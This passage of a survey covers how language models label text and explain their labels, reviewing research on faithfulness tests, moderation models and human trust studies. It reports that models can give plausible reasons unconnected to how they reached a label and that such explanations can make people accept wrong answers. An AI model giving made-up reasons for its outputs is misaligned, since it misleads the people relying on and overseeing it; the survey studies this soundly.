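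The researchers also trained T5 on e-SNLI with explanations and MultiNLI with labels only. Raters accepted 82% of its explanations for MultiNLI, whereas Camburu and colleagues had found 2% of their model's explanations correct. The comparison is imperfect because different people did the grading and T5 was a much larger network that had been trained on MultiNLI labels. Still, both models learned to explain from the same dataset, so most of the difference probably comes from what T5 had learned beforehand.

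Another result supports this. With explanations for only 100 e-SNLI examples, the model still matched the human wording better than the 2018 models trained on the full set of explanations. A hundred examples can teach a model the format of an explanation, but they are hardly enough to teach it how reasons relate to conclusions. The model needed many more examples to learn to highlight phrases in the input. On film reviews, the quality of its highlights fell to almost nothing as the number of annotated reviews was reduced toward 100, perhaps because people seldom justify an opinion by copying out a list of phrases.

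### A few examples in a prompt

Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, fine-tuned versions of T5 to write "[label] because [explanation]", using just 48 examples per task. For GPT-3, a proprietary model with 175 billion parameters, they used few-shot prompting instead. They left the parameters unchanged, put 28 to 45 worked examples in the prompt, followed by a new input, and let the model continue the text.

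People rated how well the explanations justified the labels on a scale from 0 to 100. Over four tasks, GPT-3's explanations averaged 50.6, those of the largest T5 version averaged 43.4, and human-written ones averaged 76.3. With the same 48 examples per task, the largest T5 version scored 14.8 points higher on average than the smallest.

One task was to label posts as offensive or not. Every harmless post in the training data had the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive." The models learned to repeat it and scored above 90 on these posts, while GPT-3 scored 52.6 on the offensive ones. The stock sentence is an acceptable reason, but it contains no information about how the model reached a particular label.

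*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) improved the worked examples and reported that GPT-3's explanations were at least as good as crowdworkers' more than half the time on all three datasets. However, Marasović and colleagues point out that the prompt included the correct label, so GPT-3 was justifying a label it had not chosen.

Supervised fine-tuning on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers, made the worked examples unnecessary. A model trained on enough requests for explanations can treat "Explain your answer" as an instruction, and preference tuning then makes it more likely to give explanations that judges like. Siegel and colleagues note that models tuned in this way can often give plausible explanations of their decisions.

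These models can use the same skill to explain both their own labels and labels they did not choose. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, had four tuned models answer questions and then explain their answers step by step. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers gave it the correct label and had it write a new explanation for that label.

### What the two orders permit

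In predict-then-explain, the probability of the whole output is

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, y)$$

and in explain-then-predict it is

$$p(e, y \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, e)$$

where $e$ is the whole explanation. *FRAME* (2022) describes the first kind of output as a single sequence, with the label's tokens followed by the explanation's. The factor for the label, $p(y \mid x)$, does not contain $e$, so the visible explanation cannot have influenced the label.

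Even when a model gives its label before its reason, explanations in the prompt's worked examples can affect the label because they are part of the input, as Ye and Durrett (2022) point out in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. A model that writes out hidden reasoning before its answer can also base the label on that reasoning.

The decoding method can also affect which label the model gives. Greedy decoding fixes the label before generating the explanation, but beam search keeps several candidate outputs and returns the one with the highest total probability. Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.55 and its best explanation 0.02, while "negative" has 0.45 and its best explanation 0.04. The products are 0.011 and 0.018, so beam search returns "negative", even though "positive" is more probable on its own.

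In explain-then-predict, the label can depend on the explanation. *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* treats the explanation as a hidden step between input and label. That 2020 paper does so because most training examples have a label but no written explanation. To get the overall probability of a label, one adds up the probabilities of reaching it through every possible explanation:

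$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, e)$$

Suppose a model could write only two explanations for the film review. With probability 0.7 it writes that the acting makes up for the slow plot, and then gives "positive" a probability of 0.95. With probability 0.3 it writes that the slow plot outweighs the acting, and then gives "positive" 0.20. The overall probability of "positive" is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.665 + 0.060 = 0.725$$

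In a single run, the probability of "positive" is either 0.95 or 0.20, depending on which explanation the model wrote before the label, so a user who runs the model once never sees 0.725. About 8% of the runs that end in "positive" (0.060 out of 0.725) contain the explanation that argues for "negative". The same model may also give "positive" a different probability when it writes the label first, because the two prompts are different inputs.

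Ye and Durrett's experiments show that a label and its explanation can be only loosely connected. In their simplest task, they gave a model a text in which Danielle is a student, Thomas is a plumber, Mary hangs out with Danielle and James hangs out with Thomas, and asked who hangs out with a student. They checked whether each explanation was factual (true to the text) and consistent (the answer followed from it).

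| Model and order | Correct answers | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, explain-then-predict | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| OPT-175B, predict-then-explain | 39.6% | 64.0% | 81.2% |
| InstructGPT, explain-then-predict | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT, predict-then-explain | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |

OPT-175B is an open-weight base model, and InstructGPT was an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. When InstructGPT answered first, it nearly always wrote an explanation that supported its answer, but almost half of these explanations were false. For example, after wrongly answering "James", a model can write that James hangs out with Thomas and that Thomas is a student. When OPT-175B wrote the explanation first, its answer followed from the explanation less than half the time. Both models are old and weak, and a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002,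 did much better, but the formulas allow both kinds of failure at any level of ability.

A designer can force the label to depend on the explanation by hiding the input, which replaces $p(y \mid x, e)$ with $p(y \mid e)$. Camburu and colleagues did this in their second design. Accuracy fell from about 84% to 82%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64% in the better version.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, found a larger loss of accuracy on commonsense questions. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is that this usually indicates a good time. Someone who sees only that explanation and the answer choices doesn't know what the question was. On one version of the dataset, a model given human explanations alone chose the right answer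 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for a model that also saw the question.

Even hiding the input does not guarantee that the explanation describes how the model decided. Camburu and colleagues could recover the correct label from a human explanation alone 96.8% of the time, no doubt partly because the phrasing reveals it. For example, "just because" suggests a neutral pair, whatever follows. A model could choose a label internally and then give a made-up reason in phrasing that reveals the label.

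### Why training does not require a faithful reason

None of these training objectives measures whether the reason describes how the model reached its label. Pretraining and training on explanation datasets reward the model for matching the words a person wrote, and those words give the person's reasons.

Two models could compute the label for "The plot drags, but the acting saves it" differently. One might use both halves of the sentence, and the other only the word "acting." Both could still assign the same probability to the label "positive" and to each word of the explanation "the acting makes up for the slow plot." Their losses on this example would then be identical, so training would not favour the model whose explanation is true. Preference tuning and rewards for correct labels could not favour it either.

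Supervised training on such data also never has the model explain a wrong label. In Camburu and colleagues' model, the component that writes explanations received the correct label during training, but receives the model's own prediction in use. A model that writes the label and explanation as one string also learns only from explanations of correct labels, because the loss measures the explanation's probability given the correct label. When the model later mislabels a text, it still writes a justification for the label it gave, as it learned to do in training.

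Narang and colleagues acknowledged that their model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Wiegreffe and colleagues added that a large enough model could learn to label and to imitate human explanations equally well without sharing information between the two tasks. Madsen and colleagues classified explanations learned from people as rationalizations, which may help convince someone of a prediction but should not be used to explain the model.

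Replacing the human explanations with faithful ones is difficult because the right explanation depends on the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers cannot prepare such examples once and reuse them for other models, or even for later stages of training the same model. If further training stopped the word "acting" from affecting our second model's label, an explanation that had correctly named the word would become false.

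### What the model may still know about its decision

An explanation may be faithful to how the model chose the label even though the training objective doesn't require it. The label and the explanation come from the same parameters and the same context. These models are transformers, so the computation for each new token can use intermediate results from earlier positions, including the one where the model produced the label. Information about the decision may therefore still be available when the explanation begins.

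A model could lower its training loss on human explanations by reusing what it worked out to choose the label. If it chose "positive" by working out that "saves" outweighs "drags", the same result helps it predict a human explanation, which will probably mention the acting. But this only works if the model and the annotators rely on the same things. If the label came from an accidental clue that no annotator would mention, training on human explanations would teach the model to leave that clue out.

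Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for signs that T5 uses the same information to produce a label and its explanation. They added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the input and checked when the outputs broke down. For the hamburger question, the answer "have fun" and its explanation both remained sensible at low noise and failed together at a higher level. The pattern was similar across the datasets. The researchers then masked the words that most affected the explanation and retrained the model. Label accuracy fell more than when they masked random words. Masking the words most important to the label also hurt the explanations.

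They regard both results as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The noise test is particularly weak, since enough noise would make the input unreadable and disrupt both the label and the explanation even if unconnected mechanisms produced them. The masking test is better evidence that the label and explanation depend on the same words, but the model could use those words differently for each.

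More recently, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations that other models, including stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. The other models had the same input and answer, so the advantage suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the decision that is not in the visible text.

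## How accurate are the labels, and does writing an explanation change them?

Open-weight chat models label many kinds of text about as accurately as proprietary ones. Small classifiers that cannot write explanations match or beat them on several tasks. Asking a chat model to explain before it answers improves some kinds of labels much more than others.

### Open models and smaller classifiers

Cadeddu, Chessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models*, had eighteen models assign short excerpts from reports and policy documents to one of 16 United Nations development goals. The models gave labels without explanations. The score was F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of texts given a label that deserve it, with recall $R$, the share of texts deserving the label that receive it:

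$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72, slightly below their average of 0.75, because the formula penalises a gap between the two.

| Model | How the researchers adapted it | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Fine-tuning | 92.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (proprietary) | Fine-tuning | 91.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 7 examples in the prompt | 88.1% |
| BERT | Fine-tuning | 87.2% |
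| GPT-4 (proprietary) | 5 examples in the prompt | 86.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3 examples in the prompt | 86.0% |

BERT, a much smaller model from 2018 that outputs a class and cannot write text, did about as well as the open chat models given a few examples. All the scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only texts on which volunteers had largely agreed. For a text with nine votes, at least eight had to accept the label.

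*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tests newer models on posts from the social network Bluesky, using the platform's moderation criteria and no fine-tuning. The open-weight reasoning models caught 81–97% of the harmful posts and passed 91–100% of the harmless ones. Proprietary models caught 72–98% of the harmful posts and passed 93–99% of the harmless ones.

Such figures can still mean many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are harmful, and a model catches 90% of them and correctly passes 95% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful posts and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of the flagged posts are harmless. A reason with each label could help a moderator sort through them.

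### Where explaining first helps

Isolating the effect of an explanation requires having the same model label the same texts with and without one. Dhaini and colleagues included this comparison in their August 2026 study of three open-weight chat models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and the proprietary GPT-4o-mini. In one condition the model only chose an answer, and in the other it reasoned step by step before answering.

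The study covered six tasks with 168 to 310 items each. ECQA contains the commonsense questions described earlier, and e-SNLI contains the sentence pairs. In SNARKS, the model picks the sarcastic sentence from two nearly identical ones, and in Boolean Expressions it works out whether a logical formula is true. In Causal Judgment, it predicts how a typical person would answer a question about what caused an event in a short story. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, which have numerical answers rather than labels. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, first for answers given alone and then for answers given after an explanation.

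| Task | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 82.6% → 81.6% | 75.1% → 75.9% | 68.4% → 66.5% |
| e-SNLI | 59.4% → 64.6% | 43.9% → 48.8% | 59.6% → 51.0% |
| SNARKS | 57.9% → 89.7% | 55.9% → 70.9% | 47.3% → 58.5% |
| Boolean Expressions | 52.2% → 98.9% | 50.1% → 82.6% | 36.6% → 44.9% |
| Causal Judgment | 66.7% → 72.6% | 52.5% → 58.8% | 48.1% → 58.1% |
| GSM8K | 38.8% → 95.4% | 16.0% → 82.1% | 7.1% → 53.2% |

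Explaining first helped most with logic and mathematics, where the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can write down and use. It also helped a lot with sarcasm and somewhat with causal judgments. On commonsense questions it made almost no difference, perhaps because they mainly require background knowledge. On e-SNLI it raised accuracy by about 5 points for both Llama models but lowered it by almost 9 for Mistral and 2 for GPT-4o-mini. A 5-point change on e-SNLI is only about eight sentence pairs.

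Mistral's 36.6% on Boolean Expressions is worse than guessing between true and false. Some of its answers were probably in an unusable format, so part of its improvement may come from using the right format.

The six tasks don't include standard ones such as sentiment or topic classification. Classifying a film review rarely requires intermediate steps, so the results for commonsense questions and sentence pairs are probably a better guide to it than those for logic.

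### Explanations in the worked examples

Dhaini and colleagues mainly tested whether adding explanations to the worked examples in a prompt helps. Each prompt had six examples, chosen from items the model had got wrong when given no examples. The explanations, which all justified the correct answer, came from people, the model itself, GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. Human explanations existed only for ECQA and e-SNLI.

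The next table gives accuracy averaged over the four models.

| Task | Examples without explanations | Model's own | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| e-SNLI | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| SNARKS | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Boolean Expressions | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causal Judgment | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% |
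| GSM8K | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% |

The large gains were again in sarcasm and logic, while ECQA and e-SNLI barely improved. A model's own explanations helped less reliably than GPT-4o-mini's and lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks. Length does not explain the difference, because the human explanations for e-SNLI worked slightly better than the models' own, even though they averaged 11 words and the models' averaged between 49 and 77.

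Explanations can also make the labels less accurate. On e-SNLI, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 73.5% with plain examples and 80.7% with human explanations, but only 43.5% with explanations from o3-mini. For this task, the researchers had told the explaining models not to hint at the label, which may have made the explanations harder to connect to the answers. That can't be the only reason, because the Llama model reached 72.2% with explanations from GPT-4o-mini, which had the same instruction.

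Next the researchers swapped explanations between examples of the same task. Accuracy fell on average by 3.8 points when the explanations were the models' own and by 10.2 when they came from GPT-4o-mini. Explanations from a different task lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The content of the explanations therefore matters, although the models kept most of their accuracy even when the explanations were unrelated to the examples.

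It is less clear whether these gains come from the explanations in the prompt or from the model explaining before it answers. In the published template for self-explanations, the instructions put the answer first, but the worked examples put the explanation first.

### A moderation model that reasons from a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models, named 120b and 20b for their sizes, that return a label with the reasoning behind it. The user supplies a written policy and the content to judge. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy about posts that discuss cheating. The model writes a chain of thought and then decides whether the content violates the policy. A traditional moderation classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, without the policy as input, and developers must retrain it when the rules change.

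OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. Training rewarded the model for reaching the same judgements as human experts on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI has not said how many examples it used. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that the developers did not directly optimise the chain of thought in the open models.

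OpenAI deliberately did not train the model to write reasoning that looks good, because doing so might make the reasoning less informative. But this means that training doesn't correct bad reasoning either. OpenAI warns that the chain of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply, so a moderator could read a reason based on a rule that the platform doesn't have.

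| Model | Accuracy on several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking (proprietary) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

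Scores on the test with several policies look low because an answer counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of five independent policies would score 59%. The extra training raised scores by 11 to 14 points over the original gpt-oss models on this test, but by only 2.5 to 4.2 points on the two public datasets.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a reasoning model. Reasoning also takes a lot of computation, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches. For some kinds of content, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the slower model should examine. The company still supports the approach, and in March 2026 it released *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, a set of ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard.

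*BELLS-O* (2026), an independent comparison, also found that a smaller specialised model detected more harmful content. It used 100 harmful exchanges in each of eleven categories. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, caught more of them than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in ten categories. For sexual content, Qwen3Guard caught 100% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 80.7%. Detection rates favour strict systems, however, because a model that flagged everything would reach 100%.

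*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard's training data contains more than 1.19 million samples. It also describes an earlier guard model, trained to reason before judging with SFT and DPO on 127,000 samples containing 460,000 reasoning steps. This kind of supervised training teaches the form of the reasoning as well as the label, whereas OpenAI rewarded only the judgement.

*GLiGuard* (2026) argues against generating text for moderation, because producing a label token by token takes time and billions of parameters for what is basically a classification problem. Its own model is a small encoder that classifies the safety of the prompt and the response, the type of harm and the jailbreak strategy in a single pass. This is faster, but the model doesn't write a reason for its labels.

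### A classifier for mental-health text

Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *MentaLLaMA*, an early open system of this kind, for research rather than clinical use. They gathered posts and messages from ten datasets labelled for tasks such as detecting depression or identifying the cause of someone's stress. Experts wrote 350 example explanations. ChatGPT then wrote an explanation for each of about 105,000 items, given the correct label and a few expert examples. Where ChatGPT's output contradicted a label, experts checked and corrected the case.

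The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 models on 72,095 of these items. Every answer gave the label first, then the word "Reasoning" and the explanation, so the label could not depend on the explanation. They compared these models with MentalRoBERTa, a 110-million-parameter classifier that outputs only labels. The scores are F1 averages weighted by class size.

| Test set | MentalRoBERTa | Llama 2 13B without fine-tuning | MentaLLaMA-chat-13B |
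|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, Reddit | 94.2% | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Stress, Reddit | 81.8% | 36.3% | 75.8% |
| Loneliness, Reddit | 85.3% | 55.5% | 85.1% |
| Cause of stress, text messages | 68.4% | 13.2% | 63.6% |
| Type of disorder, Twitter | 89.0% | 25.3% | 75.3% |

MentalRoBERTa scored higher than MentaLLaMA-chat-13B on all eight test sets with reported results for both models, though it has less than a hundredth of the parameters. MentaLLaMA-chat-13B could handle tasks it had not been trained on, which a classifier with a fixed set of labels cannot do. It scored 72.0% on the stress test set when the researchers left the stress data out of its training, and 70.7% on the Twitter test set when they left out the Twitter data. ChatGPT scored 33.3% on the Twitter test set without examples.

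Starting from a dialogue-tuned model generally helped. The 7-billion-parameter version built on Llama 2-Chat beat the one built on the base model on eight of the ten test sets, though it did 8 to 9 points worse on the other two.

Some models did not answer in the expected format, so Yang and colleagues used another classifier, trained on the explanations, to assign each response a label. This also makes the scores uncertain, because if a response said "no" and then argued for "yes", the classifier might have labelled it "yes".

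Three psychology PhD students rated each of 200 explanations from MentaLLaMA-chat-13B on a scale of 0 to 3 for consistency, reliability, professional quality and overall effectiveness. The average was above 2.2 on all four, but professional quality was clearly below ChatGPT's.

### Editing the explanation to see whether the label changes

When a model writes its explanation before the label, researchers can edit the explanation and check whether the label changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Brauner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main versions of this test. The study used Anthropic's proprietary Claude models, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models.

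Suppose a model explains its label for a film review with "The plot is slow. The acting makes up for it." Truncation keeps only the first sentence, which tests whether the label depends on the second. Adding a mistake changes the second sentence to "The acting makes it worse," which tests whether the label follows the new content. Paraphrasing the explanation as "The story drags, but the cast rescues it" should leave the label unchanged if the label depends on the meaning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists another test, which replaces the whole explanation with meaningless filler tokens to see whether the model merely benefits from having more tokens to compute with.

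The result is the share of labels that change, so if 30 of 200 labels change, the rate is 15%. A drop in accuracy can understate that share. If 18 of the 30 changes turn a correct label into a wrong one and 12 do the opposite, accuracy falls by only 3 points.

Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depended on the written reasoning varied greatly from task to task. More capable models often depended on it less, so the researchers suggested that smaller models may be the better choice when faithful reasoning is important. They also found evidence against extra computation and information hidden in the exact wording as alternative explanations for the benefit of reasoning.

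Llama 70B's accuracy on Boolean Expressions rose from 52.2% to 98.9% when it reasoned first, so at least 46.7% of its answers must have changed. If Lanham and colleagues' finding carries over to this model, the content of the reasoning caused most of those changes. Accuracy on ECQA barely moved, which could mean that few answers changed or that the changes cancelled out.

Later studies have applied the tests to newer models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that, in every language tested, inserting a wrong final value had more effect than cutting off the last part of the reasoning. The difference was especially large for open-weight models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. Models often copied the wrong value. Larger models depended less than smaller ones on the last part of the reasoning, in line with the 2023 result.

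*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses a five-step reasoning format for questions where a retrieved document may contradict what the model learned in training. Cutting the reasoning after the second step lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6% (a 58% relative loss), and inserting a mistake lowered it to 28.0% (a 64% relative loss). Accuracy with the truncated reasoning was below the 44.7% the models averaged without any documents, probably because the cut broke the answer format. The paper therefore relies mainly on the inserted mistakes, and treats even the 64% as a likely upper limit on how much the reasoning contributed. The format improved accuracy for Claude models, but the same test gave no clear evidence that the written steps caused the improvement.

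### What an unchanged label can mean

If a label stays the same after the explanation is edited, the model may have chosen it before writing anything, in which case the explanation played no part in the choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a label chosen in advance a pre-committed answer.

The model may also have noticed the mistake and ignored it. If someone inserts "The acting makes it worse" into its reasoning and the review plainly praises the acting, a good classifier should still answer "positive". *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* points out that we may prefer this behaviour, yet the test counts it as unfaithful. Larger models can correct more mistakes, which could partly explain why their answers seem independent of the reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggests this independence could also arise because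 the models have memorised the answers or can continue the reasoning internally after the text stops.

An edit can also be too weak. The sentence removed may have repeated something the model had already written, or the label's probability may have fallen without another label overtaking it. Open weights make it possible to detect the second case. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of removing step $i$ and everything after it as

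$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the steps of the reasoning. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the score is 0.17. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the score is 0.55. A count of changed labels would miss both drops.

Whether reasoning changes a model's answer also depends on how confident the model was at the start. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning on questions where they already held a strong belief. Unfaithful reasoning was more common where the belief was weak. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor indicator of unfaithfulness by itself, since the question may just have been easy for the model.

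Changed labels also need careful interpretation. For one of their two faithfulness scores, Dhaini and colleagues had the model change its explanation as little as possible to support another answer. In a new session, the model then answered the question with the rewritten explanation as its source text. If the answer changed, the explanation counted as faithful. But the prompt told the model to consider that text, so a changed answer may show only that the model can read and follow it.

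The other score averages three tests, one of which also rewrites the explanation. The two scores disagreed on 50.4% of the explanations, about as often as two coin tosses would. Choosing worked examples by either score didn't reliably improve accuracy. Across the five tasks other than mathematics, accuracy averaged 73.7% with the examples rated least faithful by the rewriting score and 72.0% with those rated most faithful.

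## Do the explanations convince people, and do they help people catch wrong labels?

Someone who reads "Positive. The acting makes up for the slow plot" can rarely rerun the model on altered reviews, so they can usually only judge whether the reason sounds right and decide whether to accept the label. Researchers study the judgment by having people rate explanations, and the decision by having people make decisions with and without explanations. The results of these two kinds of study often differ.

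### Rating an explanation

The simplest way to test whether explanations convince people is to have people rate them. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) had three graduate students score explanations from 1 (implausible) to 3 (highly plausible), to check that DPO training for more consistent explanations had not made them worse to read. The average score was 2.92 before the training and 2.88 after it. Because both averages are so close to the maximum, the ratings can show that the training did no serious harm, but not which explanations are better.

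Pairwise choices avoid this problem because the rater has to compare two explanations. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, three crowdworkers compared each of 250 GPT-3 explanations per dataset with a human-written one. On e-SNLI, they preferred GPT-3's in 24.8% of comparisons when its prompt contained crowdworkers' explanations, and in 40.7% when the researchers had written the examples. With researcher-written examples on CoS-E, they preferred GPT-3's in 78.9% of comparisons, but many of the human explanations in CoS-E are ungrammatical, so this result is weak evidence that GPT-3's explanations are good.

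Raters also disagree a lot. Krippendorff's α measures their agreement by comparing the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

α measures how much raters agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If raters disagree on 35% of judgements where chance would produce 50%, α is 0.3. For the comparisons with the researchers' own examples, α was 0.5 on CoS-E, 0.4 on ECQA and 0.2 on e-SNLI. It was similar for direct ratings, at 0.48 for commonsense questions and 0.31 for sentence pairs. The three raters unanimously accepted only 31.5% of GPT-3's explanations for sentence pairs.

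In the same study, raters' overall acceptance of an explanation correlated most with its grammar (0.31), less with whether it supported the label (0.22), and hardly at all with whether it added new information (0.05). The researchers showed only correct labels because, in pilot studies, they had found it hard to be fair to explanations of labels they disagreed with. This makes the ratings less dependent on whether raters agree with the label, but it leaves out explanations of wrong labels, which are the ones that could mislead someone.

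A cheaper method compares the explanation with a human-written reference. A program turns each text into a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Two explanations score 1 if their vectors point the same way. *LExT* (2025) found that, with vectors from BERT, a blank explanation still scored 0.31 and an incomplete one 0.58. An explanation can also lose points for giving a good reason that the human writer didn't think of. Human references work better for highlights, because a program can count the words that both the model and the person marked.

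A language model can also rate the explanations. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) uses one such method, G-Eval, to score their clarity, coherence and structure. Chat models write clearly almost by default, so high scores on these qualities are not very informative. *ACORN* (2024) tested language models as judges on 3,500 explanations that people had rated on several aspects of quality. Larger models' ratings agreed with the human ratings about as well as another person's would, but how closely they matched the majority human rating varied by aspect. Adding a model to a panel of human raters helped only when the panel was small, and adding another person always helped more.

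Models used as judges may also rate their own writing too highly. For this reason, *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) used human raters instead of ChatGPT to judge ChatGPT's explanations, on a small sample of ten claims. The raters found these explanations more persuasive and informative than those of human experts, but too long.

None of these methods can establish whether an explanation is faithful, as a newer study of open-weight models shows. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. One group also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it had written before answering. Another saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. People found 83.0% of V3's arguments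 helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of R1's traces, even though V3 had played no part in producing the answers.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them, at least some of the time, mistook its explanations for a more or less faithful account of how it had arrived at the answer.

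### Decisions with and without an explanation

If a model were usually right, an explanation that made people accept every label would look useful. Experiments on people's decisions therefore count cases with correct labels separately from cases with wrong ones.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers judge the truth of claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Participants who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, and those who also saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation were right 74% of the time. ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time. When its verdict was correct, seeing the verdict and explanation raised people's accuracy from 61% to 87%. When its verdict was wrong, seeing them lowered accuracy from 49% to 35%.

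The comparison group in that experiment saw no verdict, so the harm may have come from the verdict rather than the explanation. Later experiments separate the two effects by also having people decide after seeing only the model's verdict.

Kim and colleagues did this with 308 people and 12 difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The answers came from a fictional model, "Theta", which was right half the time. Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each group, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had groups of 20 people answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions on which it was right 60% of the time.

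The table gives the share of correct decisions, first with the answer alone and then with the addition.

| Study | Addition to the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning trace | 60.4% → 75.0% | 45.8% → 46.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 60.4% → 74.0% | 45.8% → 42.0% |
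| Cohen and colleagues | Explanation | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept right answers in every case. Their effect on wrong answers was smaller and less consistent. Kim and colleagues found that people became 4.6 points worse at rejecting wrong answers. Palod and colleagues found a drop of 3.8 points with arguments and no drop with reasoning traces, although they write in their summary that both increased acceptance regardless of correctness. Each of their groups made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so 3.8 points is about four judgements.

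Palod and colleagues also calculate false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the right ones. There were equal numbers of each, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%. It was 43.9% when people also saw arguments for the answer. By this measure, people did worst without any explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. The result does not fit well with their conclusion that explanations create false trust.

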